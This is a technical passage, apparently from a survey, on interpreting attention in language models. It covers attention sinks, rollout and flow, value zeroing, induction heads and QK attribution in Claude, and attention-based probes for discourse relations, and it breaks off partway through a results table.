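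To test this, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. They also used texts that repeated one token, so that mixing the values changed nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the very large hidden-state entries that usually accompany a sink appeared at every position, but subsided after a different token interrupted the repetition. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

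Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in GPT-2 to particular weights. The model adds a learned vector $b_Q$ to every query, so the query-key dot product includes a term $b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$, which raises the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every later token. This term is especially large at the first position because the first layer's MLP turns that position's encoding into a vector with a few very large entries, and the key matrix maps these entries onto the direction of $b_Q$.

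Setting $b_Q$ to zero reduced the average attention on the first position from 56% to 25%. Replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced it to 2%, while erasing the first token's own embedding had no effect. But many models form sinks without $b_Q$, and others form them without the remaining parts of the circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

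Sinks can also form later in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that appear at other tokens in the middle layers, at about the depth where the first token's sink weakens. Particular MLPs create them by pushing a token's vector towards the main sink's direction. The longer the resulting vector, the more attention the token attracts and the more layers the sink lasts for.

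### Whether sinks are inert

Attention to a sink can affect a model's predictions even though the sink's value vector is already small. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors further in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse as the vectors approached zero.

Their explanation is that the sink cancels noise. A head that has found nothing relevant still gives small weights to many tokens. The transformed values of those tokens tend to point in a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between pairs, so the small contributions add up. The sink's vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about -0.2. For a head that gives weight $\alpha$ to the sink, they approximate the length of the output as

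$$\lVert o_i \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2 \kappa^2},$$

where $s$ is the length of the sink's vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the others, and $\gamma$ is the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. Take $s = 1$, $\kappa = 5$ and a cosine of -0.2, so that $\gamma = -1$. The output is then shortest when the sink gets 93% of the weight. At 100% it is longer, because nothing is left for the sink's vector to cancel.

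*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that also take in audio and video, describes the sink as adding a shared bias to all tokens. That would explain why removing the sink does damage, since later layers have adapted to the bias during training.

So sinks can affect the output without carrying information about the text. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) points out that the start token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every prompt. The weight a head puts on the start token does vary with the text, and it determines how much information from other tokens gets through. A probe trained on attention weights could pick up that variation.

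Zhu and colleagues let the start token, which can normally attend only to itself, attend to the whole prompt in one layer so that it would carry information about the prompt. Across four models that take images and text, this raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the same prompting without the change. It also weakened the sink and moved attention towards the words and images in the prompt. A sink at a later position can carry information from earlier text without this change.

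### Models with a gate

Some recent models have much weaker sinks because each head has another way to keep its output small. Qiu and colleagues multiply a head's mixture of values by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden state at the receiving position. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing. Gating cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3 uses the same kind of gate in the layers that still have softmax attention. Their own gated model did not reproduce the reduction, but it had only about a million parameters.

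Attention weights in gated models are no easier to interpret, even though the patterns look cleaner. A head may attend strongly to "but" while its gate is close to zero, so it passes on little information from that token. A norm-based measure therefore has to include the gate, which makes a token's transformed value depend on the query position.

### Mixing across layers

By the middle layers, a head that attends to "hungry" may be picking up information that came from "Bob". Weighting by length or direction doesn't solve this, because those measures also assign each contribution to the position the head attends to.

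Attention weights can stop tracking the importance of input words within a few layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and measuring the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between attention weights and importance was 0.69 in the first layer and -0.11 in the third, and the weights in the higher layers were almost uniform.

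### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. The first, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the attention patterns of all heads in each layer, giving one matrix $W^{(l)}$ per layer.
2. Replace it with $A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream.
3. Multiply the matrices, with later layers on the left.

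The product adds up every route between two tokens, as in Lee and Clark's formula, but treats each entry as the proportion of information that moves. For "Bob is hungry" and two layers, take

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

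$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 & 0 \\ 0.28 & 0.30 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, "hungry" attends three times as much to "is" as to "Bob" (0.6 against 0.2). Rollout gives them nearly equal scores, 0.30 and 0.28, because "is" had already received a good deal of information from "Bob" in the first layer.

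The result depends heavily on the 0.5 in step 2. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared what other positions contribute through attention with what a position keeps of itself, and found that the other positions' share was well below one half. If attention's share in the example were 0.2, rollout would give "Bob" 0.09 and "is" 0.17, and the near tie would disappear. Rollout also leaves out value vectors and MLPs, and averaging the heads loses any differences between them.

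Rollout has another problem in decoder-only models. Abnar and Zuidema, who used a model without a causal mask, warned that adding one would make rollout favour early tokens. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose every position gives half its attention to the first token in each of 32 layers. At each layer, rollout moves a quarter of the score remaining on other tokens to the first token, where it stays. By the end, the first token has 99.99% of the last position's score, even if its value vectors are close to zero.

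### Attention flow

The second method, attention flow, uses the same matrices $A^{(l)}$ but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the most that could pass between a later hidden state and one input token. The narrowest pipe limits each route, and routes that use the same pipe share its capacity.

In the example, "hungry" can reach "Bob" through "Bob", "is" or "hungry" in the first layer. The limits on these routes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the flow is 0.5. The flow to "is" is also 0.5, and the flow to "hungry" is 0.6. These values don't sum to 1 because the algorithm calculates each flow separately, with the full capacity of the pipes available each time.

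Both methods did far better than raw attention on the verb task. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with word importance and flow had 0.70, against 0.29 for the raw weights. But on sentiment classification with DistilBERT, an existing model, all three stayed at or below 0.14 when compared with a gradient-based measure of importance. Flow is also slow, since its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes ten thousand times as much. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for that reason.

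### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed removing a token's contribution and measuring what changes. To find how much position $i$ depends on position $j$ in a given layer, their method, value zeroing, sets $v_j$ to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output at $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the original output $\tilde{x}_i$ and the new one:

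$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big).$$

Value zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights don't change either. Attention suppression, however, moves the blocked weight to other positions. Value zeroing also accounts for the residual connection, normalisation and the MLP, because it compares the outputs of the whole layer.

They tested it on BERT with sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights picked out such words less well than random scores did, while value zeroing did best across the layers. They also combined the scores across layers with rollout and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. Value zeroing again did best, but its rank correlation was only 0.26, or 0.31 after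 they trained BERT further on the task. The figures were 0.19 and 0.14 for the norm-based measure and slightly below zero for raw attention.

Value zeroing measures only the change in a hidden state's direction, which does not necessarily change the prediction. It may also overstate the importance of attention sinks. If later layers depend on a constant vector from the start token, removing it could change the output a lot, even though the vector held no information about the text. Mohebbi and colleagues tested only encoders, so their results do not rule out either problem in decoder-only models. Later work has applied the method to coherence between sentences.

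### What researchers now use on decoder-only models

Contribution weights are the most direct successor tested on current decoder-only models. They correct for value length and direction but cover one attention layer at a time, so they don't trace information back to the input tokens. Their products across layers would be hard to interpret because some weights are negative, and multiplying two negative contributions gives a positive one.

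Another successor, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the raw weights with scores based on how close each token's transformed vector is to the attention output. These scores include the effect of value vectors but still leave out the MLP. In Mohebbi and colleagues' comparison on BERT, the method's correlations with the blanking test were 0.17 and 0.19.

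Sightline learns from examples how much each head should count, instead of using a fixed formula. The blocking experiments by Geva and colleagues and by Niwa and colleagues measure the change in the prediction, so they need no assumption about how contributions combine across layers.

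## What individual attention heads do

Each head has its own attention pattern, so researchers usually interpret patterns one head at a time. This works well when a head does the same single job in every text. The induction head, which lets a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text, comes close to this. Other heads do several unrelated jobs or share a job with neighbouring heads, so the same attention weight can mean different things.

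### Induction heads

Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The standard explanation of how a model does this involves two heads in different layers:

1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Aunt". It adds to the residual stream at "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
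2. At the second "Aunt", the query of the induction head matches keys that contain this information, so the head attends to "Sally".
3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Without the first step, the hidden state at "Sally" would contain no information about "Aunt", so the query in the second step would have nothing to match. This is an example of K-composition, in which one head's output changes the keys that a later head reads.

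The three steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so induction heads are easy to find. The induction score of a head is the average attention weight it gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978. A random head would score about 0.011.

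Zeroing the output of the top induction head made the models worse at completing repeated sequences, but zeroing the MLP in the same layer hurt at least as much. In Pythia-70m, zeroing the head changed the copying score by 1.41, and zeroing the MLP changed it by 2.16.

The matching in Claude is also less literal than the three steps suggest. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the heads active at the first "Sally" match a first name with a title before it, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads at the second "Aunt" respond to names in general, and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles.

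### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues worked this out with a method called QK attribution, which breaks an attention score into parts that people can label. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Many features are active only in a recognisable context, such as on first names, and researchers label them by that context.

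Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state at the receiving position $i$ from features $u_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and the one at the source position $j$ from features $u_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$. Substituting these sums into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\, \beta_b\, \frac{u_a W_Q W_K^{\top} u_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + r_{ij}.$$

Each term pairs one query feature with one key feature. The fraction measures how strongly the head's QK circuit connects the two, and $r_{ij}$ collects the terms that involve constants or the autoencoder's errors.

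In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the aunt is called Mary Sue, the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", and Claude continues with "Sue". The table breaks down the score that an induction head at the last "Mary" might give to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found these features, but the numbers are invented.

| Query feature at "Mary" | Key feature at "Sue" | Strengths | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
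| The token "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The token "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Token after "Mary" | 1 × 1.5 | -0.2 | -0.3 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to 4.5. If the remaining terms come to 0.5, the score is 5.0.

The attention pattern would show only that "Mary" attends to "Sue". The sum separates two reasons for this, literal repetition and a match between kinds of name. It also lets us predict that removing the "token after Mary" feature would lower the score by 2.7, making the ratio of the weight on "Sue" to the weight on any other token about 15 times smaller.

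Kamath and colleagues tested such predictions by changing features. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they chose the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only from those heads' keys at "Sally". Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

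QK attribution can also reveal that two heads with similar patterns have opposite functions. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude whether the colour of a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana". When the question said "red", a different set attended from "red" to "banana". They call the first set concordance heads, which attend when the two properties fit together, and the second set discordance heads, which attend when they don't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of both sets changed Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

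QK attribution explains the score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A score of 5.0 gives "Sue" 99% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, and half if that token also scores 5.0. Researchers can run QK attribution on the other tokens too, but they still have to look through the results by hand to find which ones mattered. Many current models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the connection between two features changes with the distance between the tokens.

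### A head that matches rhymes

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that shows what a head attends to across a large sample of ordinary text, along with the head's QK attributions. They built it because a head often behaves differently on prompts written for one task than it does elsewhere. They used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

One head differs from an ordinary induction head only in what its QK circuit matches. In a text with a line ending in "dream", it attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head wouldn't do this, because "gleam" has not appeared before. The QK attributions show a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacting with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in any induction head, making another line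 break more likely.

Other heads in Claude match words across languages, pairs of opposites, or the first items of two lists. Literal induction heads are more common in early layers, and looser ones are more common in the middle layers. The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it misses much of the looser kind.

### A head with three jobs

Earlier research at Anthropic had identified a head in an early layer that helps Claude keep track of how long its lines are. It attends from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on ordinary text, they found two more jobs:

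- **Years.** Claude's tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** It splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

Luger and colleagues then checked whether the three jobs were really different. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where the head had the most effect, and plotted each along the directions in which it varied most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. Such plots can mislead, because the directions with the most variation need not affect the attention score, so they use them only to suggest hypotheses. Here the clusters agreed with the tokens, and almost every example they looked at fitted one of the three jobs.

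Even then, their description of the head was incomplete. The attributions suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this cut-off.

### A head that selects answers

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In some heads, a query feature indicating that Claude was about to answer a multiple-choice question interacted with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and the OV circuit copied the letter B.

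Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. The head was active when Claude was about to mention something again, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers or in code that classified sentiment. Each time, the head's OV circuit copied content from the token it attended to. The key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that Claude was about to produce content of that kind.

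It is unclear whether this is one job or many. The examples use completely different features, and the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature. But when Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, it ended up close to other features that mark relevant content, although these features are almost unrelated in the residual stream. For the head with three jobs, the same check on a year feature found only other year features nearby.

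They think the answer-selection head most likely has one general job. They are not fully convinced, partly because they examined only a few examples and partly because "whatever is relevant" is too vague to test against every text.

### A head that attends to the place that does not belong

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but it doesn't pair the names one would expect. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

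To test this, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

This behavior comes from the head's QK circuit. After subtracting averages, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine of -0.47, and was almost unrelated to the keys of other cities, at 0.01. A country and its own cities are slightly similar in the residual stream (0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The head gives low scores to the matching cities and softmax moves the weight to the remaining one, so the head doesn't need to detect the foreign city.

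The head's attention pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one example, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The tokens alone don't explain this, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a".

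The Zambia feature had come from an earlier head. That head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and its OV circuit wrote Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". This is K-composition, as in the induction head. Luger and colleagues inferred the link from the earlier head's pattern and OV circuit, and blocking that head would test it more directly.

They tested the later head by changing the country. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. This is well above Zambia's 0.08, as expected, but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries can't be the whole explanation.

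The example shows why reading an attention pattern by its tokens is risky. The information that mattered at "a" came from another position, and a researcher who searched only for attention between meaningful words would have missed it.

### Splitting attention layers into cleaner units

If heads are often the wrong unit, it may be possible to learn better ones. Researchers have had some success doing this for MLPs by replacing neurons that respond to several unrelated things with a larger number of features that are easier to label. They have tried three main ways of doing the same for attention.

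The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that this produces understandable features, including some for induction. But each feature describes only what arrived at the receiving position. It has no fixed connection to particular heads, and it doesn't help explain why those heads attended where they did.

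Each feature of a multi-token transcoder has an encoder that detects something at the source position, a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that carries it to other positions, and a decoder that writes the result there. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. One attended to whatever broke a repeating pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed sign after the reversal. Because these features reuse the original attention patterns, they can't explain how those patterns arise.

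*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention, a method that trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of an attention layer. The small heads learn their own attention patterns. Each writes in only one direction, and only a few are active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original heads in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

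The small heads can be specific. He and colleagues found three that moved information about the first number in "36+62=" to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to. The small heads scored about as well as autoencoder features on an automated test of how easy they were to describe. However, most of them were inactive, and an early search found no small heads that work together through K-composition, which induction requires.

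In all three methods, each feature writes in a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits up heads that would make more sense whole. An induction head can copy almost any token, but He and colleagues found separate units for the word "you", for surnames and for abbreviations.

### Which obstacles are confirmed

There is good evidence that some heads do several jobs. Besides the line-width head, He and colleagues cite successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms and compare numbers. A stricter test, which Luger and colleagues propose as future work, would be to split such a head into heads with one job each and show that together they reproduce its output. Unlike a single MLP neuron, which always writes in the same direction, a head can write the result of each job in a different direction, so later layers may be able to distinguish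 the results.

Researchers agree less about functions spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that when they restricted each multi-token feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. He and colleagues found that about 25% of the units they learned were spread over several of the original heads. Both results are indirect because they depend on how well a replacement fits the model.

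In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple components that can extend across heads. One head in the second layer gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head". But removing a single component of the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. These heads seemed to read mostly different information from the previous token, so using several of them may let the layer move more information than one head could.

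This confirms that heads can share a job. Luger and colleagues, writing a month later, were looking for a stronger case, where a job can be understood only by viewing several heads together. They suspect that such jobs exist but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. Attention to the previous token doesn't qualify, because it is visible in one head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports such cases in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the researchers knew the correct computation in advance. Individual heads could look uninterpretable while their combined output matched the theory precisely.

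It is unclear how well the method of Bushnaq and colleagues would work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four examples that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance. With components from their own method, which ties each component to a feature in the hidden states, it succeeded 62% of the time.

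The remaining obstacle is that QK circuits can have high rank. The rank is the number of independent comparisons between query and key that contribute to the score, and it can be as large as the head dimension $d_h$, often 64 or 128. Luger and colleagues suspect that some tasks need many of these comparisons and can't be broken into simple pieces. In support of this, He and colleagues found that reducing the rank of the QK circuits made their small heads perform much worse. Jermyn and colleagues could not closely reconstruct attention patterns from a reasonable number of features that each make one comparison.

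A head may need far fewer comparisons on any one text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each QK circuit in the smallest GPT-2 into 64 comparisons. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives a drink to, so the model should continue with "Mary". When a head gave most of its attention to one token, 20 or fewer comparisons usually accounted for that token's score, and often only two or three did. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that a similar concentration developed during training in four heads of Pythia models.

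These results are compatible, because Franco and Crovella also found that the comparisons a head relies on change with the input. The answer-selection head may compare one pair of features for multiple-choice questions and another for sentiment. Each example would then look simple, but a complete description of the head would have to cover all of them, and Luger and colleagues say they are far from having one.

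## Probing attention patterns for discourse relations

Researchers can train a probe on the attention weights of every head at once, without first working out what each head does. Eichin and colleagues did this for 23 decoder-only models. A few years earlier, other researchers had looked for discourse structure one head at a time.

### Discourse trees from single heads

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied BERT and the encoder half of BART, which has both an encoder and a decoder. They wanted to know whether a head's attention weights trace the RST tree of a whole document. Their documents came already divided into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses. The method had three steps:

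1. Run the model on overlapping windows of the document, since neither model accepts long texts, and average the weights where windows overlap.
2. For each pair of units, average one head's weights between the tokens of the two units, in both directions.
3. Treat the result as a measure of how closely the units are related, and let a standard parsing algorithm find the best-scoring tree.

They built constituency trees, which group neighbouring units into longer and longer stretches, and dependency trees, which attach each unit to one other unit. The table shows how well the trees from each model's best single head matched those of human annotators on 38 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

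| Source of the tree | Constituency | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best head | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| BART, best head | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| BERT with random weights, best head | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| BART with random weights, best head | 25.3 | 12.5 |
| Simple tree | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| Parser trained on annotated trees | 72.0 | 71.2 |

The simple constituency tree joins each unit to everything that follows it. BERT's best head scores almost four times as high as this tree, but the comparison overstates what BERT learned in training, because a BERT with random weights scores 25.5. The random model's score may be partly due to chance, since it comes from the best of 144 heads. Training adds about 10 points for BERT and 14 for BART.

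For dependency trees, the simple tree is a chain in which each unit attaches to the one before it, and it is much harder to beat. BERT's best head beats it by 5 points and BART's by 1. On GUM, a collection of texts from 12 genres, BART's lead shrinks to 0.1 points. Huber and Carenini also found that the dependency trees from both models looked a lot like chains, so a head that mostly attends to neighbouring text could account for much of the score.

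Their most robust finding is that largely the same heads scored highly even in versions of the models that other people had fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, inference, summarisation or question answering. This suggests that these heads got their patterns from the original training rather than from the later task.

A tree built this way shows which units belong together, but not whether one causes or contrasts with the other. Eichin and colleagues instead gave the probe two spans that annotators had already linked and trained it to classify the relation between them.

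### A common set of labels

Eichin and colleagues wanted to train one probe on several languages and annotation schemes, so they needed labels that meant the same thing in all of them. They took their data from DISRPT (Discourse Relation Parsing and Treebanking), a benchmark that puts existing datasets into a shared format. Its organisers added relation classification in 2021, with 16 datasets in 11 languages. Eichin and colleagues used the 2023 release, which has 26 datasets in 13 languages and 224,281 labelled relations. It covers RST, PDTB and SDRT, plus a fourth scheme that links units directly as a dependency tree. English accounts for 53.5% of the relations and Italian for only 0.7%.

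The shared format did not include shared labels. Braud and colleagues counted 306 different ones in the 2023 data. Eichin and colleagues mapped them onto 17 classes in five groups:

| Group | Class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Temporal | Events in sequence or at the same time |
| Structuring | Structuring | Lists, alternatives, headings |
| Thematic | Framing | Background and circumstances |
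| | Attribution | Who said or thought something |
| | Mode | How something happens |
| | Reformulation | The same content in other words |
| | Comparison | Similarities |
| | Elaboration | Further detail |
| Causal-argumentative | Causal | Cause and effect |
| | Adversative | Contrast, concession and other incompatibilities |
| | Explanation | Reasons and justifications |
| | Evaluation | Judgements and comments |
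| | Contingency | Conditions |
| | Enablement | Purposes and goals |
| Topic management | Topic-adjustment | Corrections and interruptions |
| | Topic-change | Shifts of topic, and spans of equal weight joined together |
| | Topic-comment | Questions with answers, problems with solutions |

In the unified set of discourse relations, "Bob is hungry, but he goes on working" is Adversative, and the version with "so" is Causal. PDTB calls the latter relation Contingency, but the unified set uses that name only for conditions.

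Some of the mapping is debatable. PDTB's Conjunction is a very general relation for spans simply joined by a word such as "and". Eichin and colleagues put it under Topic-change, so a probe can score well on that class without detecting any change of topic. Braud and colleagues gave Conjunction its own class in their labels for the 2025 competition. They also separated contrast from concession, and alternatives from headings. Both sets have 17 classes, but accuracies on them are not directly comparable.

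### Three numbers per head

A probe needs the same number of inputs for every example, but attention patterns grow with the length of the text. Eichin and colleagues therefore kept only three weights from each head: the largest weight between the two spans, the largest within the earlier span and the largest within the later one. If $S_1$ contains the positions of the earlier span and $S_2$ those of the later span, the three numbers for one head are

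$$c = \max_{i \in S_2,\, j \in S_1} a_{ij}, \qquad d_1 = \max_{i, j \in S_1} a_{ij}, \qquad d_2 = \max_{i, j \in S_2} a_{ij}.$$

As before, $i$ is the receiving position and $j$ the source. The formula for $c$ in Eichin and colleagues puts the earlier span's index first and the later span's second, which makes sense if the first index is the source. If the first index were the receiving position, as in the row convention used here, the formula would select attention from the earlier span to the later one. The causal mask sets those weights to zero, so $c$ would be zero for every head and every text. Eichin and colleagues also state that they use only the unmasked half of the table, which fits the source-first reading.

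The next table gives invented attention weights for one head on "Bob is hungry so he eats". The input begins with a start token, followed by the earlier span, "Bob is hungry", and the later span, "so he eats".

| Receiving position | Start | Bob | is | hungry | so | he | eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
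| **is** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **hungry** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **so** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| **he** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **eats** | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For $c$, we look at the rows "so", "he" and "eats" and the columns "Bob", "is" and "hungry", where the largest weight is 0.45, from "he" to "Bob". The largest weight within the earlier span is 0.30, from "is" to "Bob", and the largest within the later span is 0.15, from "eats" to "so". This head contributes these three numbers.

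In this example, pooling discards the weight of 0.37 from "so" to "hungry", which therefore has no effect on $c$, even though it looks more relevant to the relation than the maximum of 0.45. The 0.45 comes from a pronoun and the name it refers to, which would be just as strongly linked if the connective were "but". Pooling also discards which tokens produced each maximum.

The start token lies outside both spans, so attention to it is not counted. The remaining weights are not rescaled, which avoids making a nearly inactive head look active. However, if a model uses no start token and the earlier span opens the text, the first word attends to itself with weight 1, so $d_1$ equals 1 for every head and carries no information.

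### The classifier

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the pooling gives $3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3{,}072$ numbers for each relation. With these numbers as the vector $\mathbf{a}$, the probe computes

$$\mathbf{y} = \sigma\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2\big).$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the input to 512 values, and $W_2$ turns those into 17 outputs, one for each class. The function $\sigma$ maps each output to the range from 0 to 1. The non-linear tanh step lets the probe learn combinations, for example that a high weight in one head indicates a contrast only when the weight in another head is low. The language model stays fixed, and the probe for Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million trainable parameters.

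Eichin and colleagues ran each model on whole documents, in windows of up to 4,000 tokens for most models, and collected the attention weights for all the annotated relations in a window at once. The weights can therefore reflect text before both spans. When training the probe, they penalised errors on rare classes more heavily so that it would not simply favour the common ones.

### How accurate the probes were

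The best probe used Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters, and its accuracy averaged 58.2% across the 26 datasets. In this average, a dataset with about 500 relations counts as much as the main PDTB dataset, which has almost 48,000.

| Source | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Aya-23-35B | 58.2% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9% |
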